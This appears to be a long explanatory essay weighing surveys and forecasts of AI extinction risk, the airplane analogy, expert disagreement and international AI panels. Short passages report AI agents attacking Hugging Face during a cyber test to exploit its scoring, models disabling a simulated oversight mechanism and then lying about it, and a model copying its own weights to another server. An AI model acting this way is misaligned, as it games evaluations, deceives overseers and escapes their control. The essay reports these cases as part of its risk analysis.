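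AI Impacts carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the main figures. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Of the 1,489 people who answered across the three versions of the question, 51% said 10% or more and 26% said 25% or more.

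Harari, Harris and Raskin had little evidence for their claim about half of AI researchers, but a survey with nine times as many answers now supports it. The claim still needs two qualifications. First, the survey question covers severe and permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Shortening the result to a 10% chance that AI "will kill us all" leaves out disempowerment. Grace concedes that nobody knows how respondents divide their probability between the two, and that some wrote in outcomes other than extinction.

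The phrase "engineers who built it" also needs qualifying. AI Impacts says its sample probably underrepresents researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences it samples from. Some of these people have given estimates in public. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Palisade Research, a nonprofit, released video interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. In these, Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about one in two, and Neel Nanda said it was at least 10%, which he called absurdly high.

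Palisade's interviewees most resemble the engineers in the comparison, but they are not a representative sample of the people who build AI. Palisade found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports. Nobody has published a figure for what half of the builders think.

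### Greatest worry and probability

A survey from University College London (UCL) appears to contradict all this. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey in June and July 2024, and analysed the 4,260 completed responses. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories. Only 3% of the answers named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. A separate category, "alignment and control", had another 4%, so up to 7% may have meant something like the danger in the AI Impacts question.

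A member of the team described the results under the title *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered that the survey suggests they are not. The survey question doesn't support that conclusion, because each person could name only one greatest worry. A researcher might think that AI is almost certain to flood the next election with fake videos and has a 10% chance of ending humanity this century. If the election bothers her more, she will truthfully tell UCL that she worries most about misinformation and tell AI Impacts that she puts extinction at 10%. If every AI researcher were like her, AI Impacts would find that all of them put extinction at 10%, while UCL would find that none of them worry about it most.

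Conversely, someone who puts extinction at 1% may still name it as their greatest worry because so much would be lost. The UCL figure could therefore be higher or lower than the share of researchers who think extinction is at least 10% likely.

AI Impacts' own respondents show the same pattern. In the fourth survey, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while only 46% said this about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Many of the people who gave a catastrophe a 10% chance were evidently more concerned about something else.

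The UCL result is a problem for the airplane comparison, though. Engineers who thought their plane had a 10% chance of crashing would be very unlikely to name a lesser problem when asked "What one thing most worries you about this plane?" The AI researchers' answers suggest that, for many of them, the 10% isn't a settled judgement that dominates their thinking about AI, as it would be for the engineers thinking about their plane. Some may have come up with a number only when surveyed. They may also mean the 10% but worry less about a danger with no date than they would about a crash within hours, or they may have taken "AI" to mean the products people use now.

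The two teams also disagree about method. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain they are and how much they differ. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticised the framing of the questions. Grace counters that the UCL team reports no effort to reduce or measure bias from people who did not respond. The UCL team's response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 surveys it analysed are 4.3% of the invitations, compared with 8% for AI Impacts' fourth survey, so neither is a reliable census of the field. Although open questions are a good way to learn what people care about, only asking for a probability directly measures how likely they think something is.

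### Forecasts that depend on the pace of progress

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports more recent numbers. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts gave estimates for two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and with rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

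| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The panel is less pessimistic than AI Impacts' respondents, even though both give a figure of 10%. The panel's 10%, in the last row, is for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and it applies only if progress is rapid. Such a catastrophe should be more likely than extinction because it is much less severe. Someone who thought the two progress scenarios equally likely, and the only ones possible, would put the risk at about 6%. However, AI Impacts' question also counts disempowerment without mass death, which the panel's does not.

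In the airplane comparison, the experts think the danger of the flight depends heavily on how the plane is flown, which supports slowing down rather than refusing to board. But the AI Impacts respondents don't agree even on slowing down. When asked which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. Nearly two thirds did not prefer to slow down, although the group's median estimate of disaster was 10%. Aircraft engineers probably wouldn't answer this way about a plane they thought was that dangerous.

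### What engineers know about planes

Engineers base their estimates of the chance that a plane will crash on tests and records. In probabilistic risk assessment, they list the ways a system could fail, estimate how often each part fails, and combine the results. If each of two engines fails on one flight in 100,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail on one flight in 10 billion. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) want to apply this method to AI. They argue that people who assess AI risks now often rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions, and frequently don't seriously try to cover the different ways harm could occur.

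Aircraft engineers can also check their estimates against what happens. *Airliner Crashes that Shouldn't Have Happened* uses an example in which one take-off in 300,000 ends in a fatal crash. A Boeing 737 Max 8 takes off about 1,000 times a year, so at that rate an airline with 300 of them would lose one a year on average. If engineers had promised a much lower rate, everyone would soon find out. Boeing did make a serious mistake with this plane. It installed a system that pushed the nose down automatically and did not describe it in the flight manual, and regulators grounded the plane after two fatal crashes. Aircraft engineers deserve trust partly because crashes expose their errors and force them to make corrections.

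AI researchers have no such rate for extinction and can never have one, because extinction would happen only once. They instead report degrees of belief, meaning how strongly they expect something given all they know. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton said that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain* (2026).

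Beliefs like these can change a lot with the wording of a question. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every *occupation*, the date was 2098. An engineer's estimate of the load that will break a wing does not depend on wording, because the engineer can load a wing until it breaks.

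Sundin goes further and says there is no airplane. He wrote in 2023 that nobody knew how to build a superintelligent AI, so asking AI researchers about its dangers was like asking the Wright brothers about the risks of flying in a jumbo jet. The objection has weakened somewhat since then, because AI companies now run systems that act on their own and sometimes do dangerous things that nobody asked for. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face during a cyber test, mainly to find out how the test was scored so they could exploit the scoring. Researchers can learn from such incidents, as engineers learn from a prototype that behaves strangely, but engineers can't work out the crash rate of a later and much larger model from that prototype.

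AI may eventually acquire something like an accident record. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Some forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, AI will become more like aviation, where each crash makes the next less likely. But learning from accidents will not help if humanity might not recover from the first serious failure.

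### Ignorance and the alternative to flying

Defenders of the comparison can accept all of this and still argue that the weakness of the researchers' estimates is a reason for more caution. No sensible passenger would board a plane whose builders said they did not know how to estimate its chance of crashing. Aviation authorities also require the manufacturer to show that a plane is safe, rather than requiring passengers to show that it is dangerous.

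With this reply, the argument no longer depends on the survey, and it would work equally well if AI researchers had refused to give any numbers. But not knowing the exact probability of a disaster can't be enough to justify a ban. Nobody knows the exact probability that a new vaccine or a new kind of battery will end the world either, and few people would ban them for that reason. There must also be some particular reason to think that a disaster is possible, and the survey gives modest support for one. As Grace argues, people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and the answers show that this is false. In the airplane comparison, such answers can justify a serious inspection of the plane even if they can't establish its crash rate.

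The AI case is also worse than the airplane case because passengers choose whether to fly. If a company builds an AI that ends humanity, everyone dies, including people who never agreed to the risk.

The premise that people can stay safely on the ground is harder to defend. A holidaymaker who refuses to board loses only a holiday, but a patient whose disease has a 50% chance of killing her may sensibly accept an operation with a 10% risk of death, a risk she would never accept on a flight. Whether to accept the risk from AI therefore depends on what AI would bring and on what would happen without it. AI researchers expect a lot of good. In the 2022 survey, they gave an extremely good long-run outcome an average probability of 24%, against 14% for an extremely bad one, and 87% of the UCL respondents thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

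One benefit could be protection from other catastrophes, and the 2026 panel's forecasts give a rough idea of its size. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. Medians do not subtract exactly, but that leaves about 5 points for all other causes. By these estimates, even an AI that prevented every other catastrophe would remove less risk than it added. The case for rapid progress must therefore depend on other benefits, such as cures and prosperity, or on a belief that the experts' 10% is too high.

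Another difficulty with the airplane comparison is that one country or company can hold back from developing AI while its rivals go ahead. People who cite this as a reason to proceed accept some risk in exchange for leadership in AI. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a survey of US national security experts on this trade-off. The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Most of the experts thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was already at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of leadership.

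Members of the public seem more cautious still. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a survey of 933 Australians. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if this cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

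### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

In the same survey, 94% of respondents expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, says causes about 150 deaths a year. He wrote that forecasters put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher and AI experts put it 30,000 times higher. He compared the lower figure to five Dreamliners (large Boeing passenger jets) crashing every day.

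His article does not show the division, but using the 2022 tournament's medians gives results very close to both numbers. Superforecasters' medians were 0.38% for extinction and 2.13% for a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity, while AI experts' were 3% and 12%. The following reconstruction assumes that the world population is 8 billion and that every catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of it.

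| Step | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction: probability × 8 billion | 0.38% → 30.4 million | 3% → 240 million |
| Lesser catastrophe: probability × 800 million | 1.75% → 14 million | 9% → 72 million |
| Expected deaths by 2100 | 44.4 million | 312 million |
| Expected deaths per year, over 75 years | 592,000 | 4.16 million |
| Divided by 150 airline deaths per year | about 3,950 | about 27,700 |

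The Dreamliners fit as well, since 592,000 deaths a year is about 1,620 a day, or five planes with 324 people on each.

If Noetel calculated the number this way, it converts one uncertain event into a yearly average. Daily plane crashes would be certain and visible, whereas the superforecasters see about a 98% chance that no AI catastrophe of this size will happen by 2100. The average also spreads the risk evenly over 75 years. Noetel writes that Australians *currently* face this level of risk, but the 2026 panel put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 at only 1%, even if progress is rapid.

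The comparison also depends on the unit of risk. Noetel gives the risk of dying as 1 in 30 million per flight, which with 150 deaths a year implies about 4.5 billion passenger journeys. By the calculation above, each person's risk of dying from AI is about 1 in 13,500 a year. That is about 2,200 times the risk for someone who flies once a year, but only 44 times the risk for someone who flies fifty times. The factor of 4,000 compares total deaths worldwide, but people who say AI should be as safe as flying are more likely to be thinking of the risk to a passenger on one flight.

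The division also compares airline deaths, which investigators count, with a figure for AI that comes from opinions. One more crash with 300 people on board would triple the airline total and reduce the factor to about 1,300. Over two thirds of the AI figure depends on the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction. Noetel attributes his range of 2% to 12% to people with proven records in forecasting tournaments, but in the 2022 tournament only the superforecasters had qualified by their records. The 12% was the AI experts' median.

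The finding that AI causes more expected deaths than aviation is much more secure than the estimate of how many more. If the superforecasters' probabilities were a hundred times too high, AI would still cause about 40 times as many expected deaths a year as aviation. They would have to be about 4,000 times too high for the two to be equal. A sceptic who thinks AI has practically no chance of killing a tenth of humanity can believe they are that far off, and no accident statistics could prove the sceptic wrong in the way they could refute an airline's claims about its safety.

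## What disagreement means in a young field

Researchers' estimates of the risk from AI range from practically zero to more than 50%, and some people treat this disagreement as evidence against the risk. In an online discussion of a proposal to shut down AI development, a self-described layperson observed that some leading researchers, such as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, seemed to see almost no risk, while others were very worried. The layperson didn't trust their own judgement of the arguments, and reasoned that an argument that had failed to convince people who knew more might well contain a flaw.

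To support this, the layperson compared AI with climate science. They said the vast majority of climate scientists agreed within 15 years of the 1979 Charney report, while serious AI researchers had been warning of catastrophe since about the 2000s and still had not won over their colleagues. If the evidence were good, they argued, the experts should have agreed by now.

### How fast should experts agree?

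Another participant replied that a date 15 years after the Charney report was not obviously early, because the report appeared more than a century after the industrial revolution. Counting from Arrhenius's estimate in 1896, climate scientists took about a hundred years to reach consensus.

The starting date for AI is just as uncertain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces the fear of losing control of AI back to the mid-twentieth-century computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. They resemble Arrhenius more than Charney, because they had an idea long before anyone could test it. The nearest counterpart in AI to the Charney panel's official review may be the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, in which case the 15 years would end in 2040. Other pairings are defensible, but the argument fails unless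 both periods are counted from similar events.

The layperson's account also slightly overstates the climate consensus. Twelve years after the Charney report, only 66% of the scientists in Gallup's survey thought human-induced warming was already occurring.

The participant who questioned the starting date also suggested that climate scientists had an easier task, because they could presumably observe the warming by the 1970s, whereas nobody in the 2000s had a comparable graph for extinction from AI. This is only partly right, because although scientists had clearly measured the rise in carbon dioxide by 1979, the IPCC did not find a discernible human influence on the climate until 1995. Still, climate scientists knew what to measure, and they came to agree as the records grew longer.

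Bengio and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. This trend measures what AI can do, so it corresponds to the carbon dioxide record, not the temperature record. Climate scientists could also estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide would cause, but nobody has a similar estimate of how much danger comes with a given increase in AI's abilities. Much of the disagreement among experts is about this.

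### Is AI safety where climate science was in the 1970s?

In a related discussion, a commenter argued that AI safety researchers should be compared with the climate scientists of the 1970s and 1980s, not today's. The commenter wanted to explain why AI safety researchers have no ready solution. The first scientists to worry about global warming were not experts on solar panels, batteries or steelmaking, and other people took decades to develop those technologies.

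That is a reasonable defence of researchers who describe a problem they can't yet solve. But the comparison is a poor excuse for the lack of consensus, because any small group with an unpopular warning can say that it is where climate science was in the 1970s, whether or not the warning is correct. The commenter was also mistaken in thinking that the early climate scientists worked before computer models. The Charney panel based its estimate on several models, and later measurements could have contradicted that estimate.

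To make the comparison testable, AI safety researchers would need predictions that could fail in the same way. Suppose they predicted that, without better safety methods, the share of test runs in which a leading model disables its own monitoring will double with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. If the share is 2% now, it should reach 16% after three such increases, and the prediction is wrong if it stays at 2% or falls.

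The test would also have to rule out other explanations, as measurements of the cooling stratosphere ruled out a brighter sun as the cause of global warming. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. A sceptic can say that the instruction prompted this behaviour. That explanation would be much less convincing if models did the same thing under ordinary instructions, and did it more often as they became more capable.

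Changes in opinion could provide a further test. If AI safety is at an early stage of the same process, researchers who were not worried at first should move towards agreement as results come in. Estimates across the field would have to become less spread out, as well as higher on average. The median answer in AI Impacts' surveys recently doubled from 5% to 10%, but that could happen even if the most sceptical half of researchers still gave answers of 5% or less.

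### When a missing consensus counts against a claim

A likelihood ratio can show how strong the layperson's argument is, with the *absence* of a consensus now serving as the evidence.

In an invented example, experts in a mature field have had plenty of time and data to assess a claim. If the claim were true, they would probably have agreed on it by now, so the probability of no consensus would be only 0.10. If it were false, the probability would be 0.95. Experts in a young field would probably not have agreed yet whether the claim was true or false, so the corresponding probabilities would be 0.90 and 0.97.

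| Field | Consensus missing if the claim is true | Consensus missing if it is false | Ratio | A 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Young | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 48% |

The lack of consensus cuts the odds that the claim is true to about a tenth in the mature field, but hardly changes them in the young one. A lack of consensus is therefore strong evidence against a claim only when experts would probably have agreed by now if the claim were true.

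These figures treat a divided field the same as one whose experts agree that the claim is *false*. Both lack consensus in favour of the claim, but the difference between them can be large. Suppose the probabilities in the mature field are divided as follows.

| Experts in the mature field | If the claim is true | If it is false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree that it is true | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 |
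| Are divided | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Agree that it is false | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.014 |

Someone who starts at 50% and finds the experts divided should lower their estimate to about 26%, not 10%. AI researchers are divided, and nobody has shown that most of them reject the risk. So even if AI research were a mature field, the layperson's argument would be weaker than it looks.

The weight of disagreement as evidence also depends on how long it has lasted. Suppose a true claim has a 5% chance of winning a consensus in any given year, while a false one has a 0.1% chance. After 15 years, a true claim is 0.47 times as likely as a false one to still lack a consensus, and after 40 years it is 0.13 times as likely. On these assumptions, the layperson is right that continued disagreement counts against a claim, and it counts more with each decade. But if a true claim has only a 1% chance each year,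 it is still 0.87 times as likely as a false one to lack a consensus after 15 years. We can't infer which rate applies to AI from the history of climate science, which is a single case that people chose as a comparison because the scientists reached a consensus.

One participant in the discussion argued that we should expect a low rate of agreement because arguments about existential risk from AI are philosophical, not scientific. They said these arguments use informal terms and have no tested model behind them, and that philosophers often disagree for centuries. If so, we can learn very little about the risk from continued disagreement. But this defence also makes it harder for those who warn about AI to persuade a layperson who can't judge the arguments. Since experts would be divided whether or not the risk was real, their opinions give the layperson no reason to believe the warning.

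The layperson had asked why the experts disagree. Another participant was wary of psychological explanations, because each side can accuse the other of bias without resolving the question. They preferred to look for a claim that the two sides dispute and that would change one side's mind if it were settled. Bengio and colleagues partly do this. They say that experts disagree about the risk mainly because they disagree about what future AI systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. These questions are hard, but researchers can collect evidence on each of them.

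### The Manhattan Project comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the disagreement among experts about the risk from AI shows that AI research is an immature field. By contrast, they suppose that roughly 100 of 100 Manhattan Project scientists agreed about the danger of thermonuclear war.

Their figure is a supposition that would be hard to check. Thermonuclear weapons get much of their energy from fusion, and nobody tested a full-scale one until 1952, years after the project had ended. In 1945, the project's scientists would have had to guess how powerful such weapons would be and how many each side would own. By 1960, they might well have agreed, but so would many people with no training in physics. That kind of agreement is weak evidence that a field is mature.

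The two claims also differ in that the one about thermonuclear war assumes the war happens, while the one about AI does not assume that anyone will build a superintelligent system or that it will turn against people. To make the claims comparable, one could ask AI researchers whether humanity would be in grave danger *if* a machine far more capable than people were trying to destroy it. Many who think this will never happen could still answer yes.

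Alternatively, one could ask the physicists for the total probability of a nuclear catastrophe, which is the probability of a thermonuclear war multiplied by the probability that such a war would be catastrophic. If every physicist put the second probability at 90%, but their estimates of the chance of war ranged from 1% to 50%, their totals would range from 0.9% to 45%. A survey would have found them about as divided as AI researchers are now, even though they all agreed about what the weapons could do.

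A closer parallel to the worry about AI would be the fear that a bomb might do something its designers had not intended. Some Manhattan Project scientists, for example, wondered whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger point when they say that experts in a mature field do not usually disagree about how a machine operates. But disagreement about extinction is a poor test of maturity, because climate researchers also disagree about it and their field is well established. Bengio and colleagues describe problems that show more directly than a count of opinions that the understanding of AI is immature. They say that the inner workings of AI models remain poorly understood, that test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that the problem of aligning AI with human intentions is still open.

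Immaturity usually makes a technology less dangerous. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, when physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building a nuclear weapon, so an observer could have concluded from their disagreement that no city was in danger yet. They argue that AI is different because companies "grow" their systems by training them on data and do not need to understand what results. They ask readers to imagine physicists who could grow ever larger bombs while still disputing how the bombs worked.

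This is the strongest part of their argument, and it does not depend on the 100 physicists. Disagreement is reassuring only if people must resolve it before they can build a dangerous system. Developers keep making more capable systems without resolving it, so the disagreement does not indicate that the danger is far away.

However, the field's immaturity also weakens confident predictions of doom. If nobody understands how AI systems work, it is hard to see how anyone could be nearly certain that a superintelligent one would kill everyone. Similarly, an early chemist who could not explain why a mixture sometimes exploded had no grounds for being certain that the next batch would explode.

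Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that predicting failure takes less knowledge than predicting success. Nobody needs to understand aerodynamics to predict that a plane won't fly if its builders don't understand it. But most planes that can't fly stay on the runway and harm no one. Even if the builders won't achieve what they intend, concluding that everyone will die also requires knowing that most ways of failing are fatal and that nobody will be able to correct the first mistakes. An immature field can't establish these things with much confidence.

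The immaturity of AI research should move people away from both very low and very high estimates of the risk. This applies equally to LeCun's dismissal of the danger and to estimates of 99%. The effect on policy is less balanced, because even a 10% chance of everyone dying would be extremely high.

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that readers examine the arguments and decide for themselves. The layperson in the online discussion did not feel able to do this, which is why they had asked about the experts.

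### Karnofsky's case against waiting

Karnofsky considers a reader who finds the claims about AI too wild, does not trust their own judgement, and notices that the people discussing the claims are few and similar to one another. This reader would rather wait until a mature field of hundreds or thousands of experts has reached the kind of consensus that exists on climate change. Karnofsky has felt most of this himself and agrees that the discussion is too small and insular, but he gives three reasons not to wait.

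There may not be time to wait for the field to develop. He compares transformative AI to a slower COVID-19 pandemic with higher stakes, and to a faster version of climate change. If greenhouse gas emissions had only recently begun to rise and climate science did not exist, he says, it would be a bad idea to wait decades for that science to develop before cutting emissions.

Taking a claim seriously is a good way to find out what is wrong with it. Karnofsky claimed that this could be the most important century in history, largely because of AI. He and his colleagues first tried to test the claim by talking to AI researchers and economists, but their arguments were too vague for anyone to refute. They then wrote technical reports and paid outside experts to review them, and he thinks the claim survived. He thinks any better critics are more likely to respond once the claim is widely known.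 He also finds it hard to see how a fringe claim could ever become accepted if everyone ignored claims that lacked a consensus.

**Someone who always waits for expert consensus will never be among the first to act on an important problem.** Karnofsky accepts some risk of self-delusion to avoid this. A similar problem arose with GiveWell, which he used to work on. GiveWell recommends charities based on strong evidence such as randomised trials, and people sometimes told him that this standard would rule out some of the best opportunities to do good. He came to agree.

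The obvious objection is that the same reasons would support acting on many fringe claims. Someone who believes a new radio technology will soon sterilise the population can also say that there is no time to wait, that publicity will attract any good rebuttals, and that every true discovery began on the fringe. Most such claims are false, and a society that acted on all of them would waste enormous sums.

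Karnofsky has a partial answer. He recommends acting only on claims that people have investigated as far as they reasonably can, finding no flaw except the lack of consensus and the risk of self-delusion. Most fringe claims fail this test because experts have already examined and rejected them. His own claim contradicted no expert consensus that he knew of, and his estimates of when transformative AI would arrive were close to those of AI researchers.

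His argument therefore depends mostly on the quality of the investigation. The organisation that produced the reports also chose and paid the reviewers, and some of the reviewers disagreed significantly with parts of the reports. A layperson who investigates alone may also miss a flaw because they lack the training to see it, which is why they wanted a consensus to rely on.

How much the objection matters depends on how expensive the action is. Suppose that 100 alarming claims survive a careful amateur's inspection, that one of them is true, and that early action on it would prevent $100 billion of harm. Spending $100 million on each claim would cost $10 billion in total, a tenth of the harm prevented, but spending $10 billion on each would cost $1 trillion, ten times the harm prevented. Karnofsky's reasons are good enough to justify research, outside review and preparation, but not, by themselves,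 something as costly as shutting down an industry. A shutdown would require either a higher probability that this claim is true or much more harm to prevent, and those who favour one believe that both conditions are met.

His first reason also has to be weighed against the risk of acting too soon. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed, while those who act too early may lock in measures that do not work. The second danger was smaller for climate policy, because burning less fossil fuel would reduce warming whatever the details. It is less clear which rules would make an AI system safe if nobody knows how it would go wrong.

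As for Karnofsky's second reason, the claims about AI have become widely known since he wrote in 2021, and they have received far more criticism. So far the critics have not produced a rebuttal that most experts accept, nor have they accepted his view.

### AI's counterparts to the IPCC

AI now has something like the IPCC, which the layperson had also said it lacked. Governments that attended a 2023 summit on AI safety started the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026. In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which, according to SpaceDaily, is meant to be for AI what the IPCC is for global warming.

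The existence of such bodies does not show that experts agree, since the IPCC existed for years before it found a human influence on the climate. How these bodies work affects what readers can infer from their reports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares the UN panel with the IPCC, where governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries. The two AI bodies give governments much less control.

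| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Experts write the reports, under leaders whom governments appoint | Yoshua Bengio leads a team of over 30 writers, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers | 40 experts whom the General Assembly confirmed |
| What governments can do to the text | Comment on drafts and approve summaries | Comment through the advisers they nominate | Nothing, since the panel decides on the content |
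| How it treats disagreement | Seeks wording that governments and scientists can accept | Describes the competing views of experts | Includes findings on which its members broadly agree |
| Time between reports | Six to seven years | About a year | A year |

Countries disagreed about the UN panel's independence during the negotiations. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel was run, and richer countries opposed this. Both groups wanted to protect it from technology companies, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Members serve three-year terms, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, and plan a fuller report for 2027.

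The faster schedule suits a technology that changes quickly, but it leaves less time for review than the IPCC's long cycle, which allows many people to check each draft. The evidence can still be outdated. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers research published before December 2025, so it omits anything AI systems did in 2026.

Bengio and colleagues report disagreement about loss of control without trying to resolve it. They define loss of control as when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The outcomes some experts take seriously include human extinction. They write that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts consider such scenarios implausible because they think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think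 the scenarios are likely enough to deserve attention, given how bad they would be.

The report is more definite about the present. It says current systems show early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would allow loss of control. In one laboratory study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to a new server. But models could not reliably complete other steps required for spreading by themselves, such as passing cloud computing companies' identity checks.

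The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that science offers no guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions. This is consistent with the other report's "varies greatly", though it sounds more alarming. The panel agreed that nobody can guarantee control. Someone who thinks a catastrophe extremely unlikely can accept that, just as a passenger can accept that nobody can guarantee a safe flight. The panel did not agree on how likely a loss of control is.

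The two reports are not independent either. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and at least two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. If both reports reach the same conclusion, a reader should not count this as two separate opinions.

### What a consensus report can hide

A report that includes only what a panel's members agree on can conceal how much they disagree. The UN panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement. But its other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said the panel was cautious and required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The panel says no member is expected to endorse every point, but it does not say who rejected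 which points or how many members must agree before a consensus counts as broad.

This rule could hide dissent in two ways. If 34 of the 40 members accept a finding, the report may state it without mentioning that six reject it. And if 12 of the 40 think that AI has a real chance of causing human extinction, the report may not mention extinction, because 12 members are far from a consensus. Leaving out a minority view makes sense for most scientific questions, but a policymaker would want to know that nearly a third of the panel took a catastrophic risk seriously. The rule could also leave out the view of a minority who think the whole danger is exaggerated.

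There is no evidence that the UN panel has suppressed anyone's view, and its members may agree about nearly everything in the report. But readers can't tell, for the same reason they couldn't tell how far the geneticists of 1956 really agreed about radiation.

Reporting disagreement in words does not fully solve the problem. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find loss of control implausible and others do not, which would be true whether the experts were evenly split or 95 of 100 were on one side, so a reader who assumes an even split could be badly wrong. Either body could avoid this with little effort by asking its experts to estimate the main probabilities anonymously and publishing all the answers, with short explanations from the experts who gave the highest and lowest estimates. If it did so for every edition, readers could also see whether the estimates were moving closer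 together, as they should if the comparison with climate science in the 1970s holds.

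## Expert agreement about catastrophes that have never happened

Publishing every expert's estimate would show how far they disagree about AI, but not whether any of them can judge the risk. Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence of expertise, and nobody has a track record on human extinction. People still trust astronomers about asteroids and physicists about particle colliders, though nobody has seen either kind of disaster destroy a civilisation. These experts must have something that makes up for the missing record, and AI researchers may or may not have it.

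### Why experts need feedback

Psychologists used to give two conflicting accounts of experts. Those who studied decisions found that experts made serious errors, while those who studied thinking found that experts outperformed novices in nearly every way. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that both accounts were correct but incomplete, because the two groups had studied different kinds of work. The decision researchers had mostly examined people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while the researchers on thinking had concentrated on fields with stable subject matter, such as physics.

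Shanteau found real expertise among astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, livestock judges, accountants and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they did some of their tasks well and others badly. The successful experts tended to work on predictable problems, have plenty of experience and see outcomes that showed them whether they had been right.

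Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reached a similar conclusion from opposite starting points. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein had spent much of his studying people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

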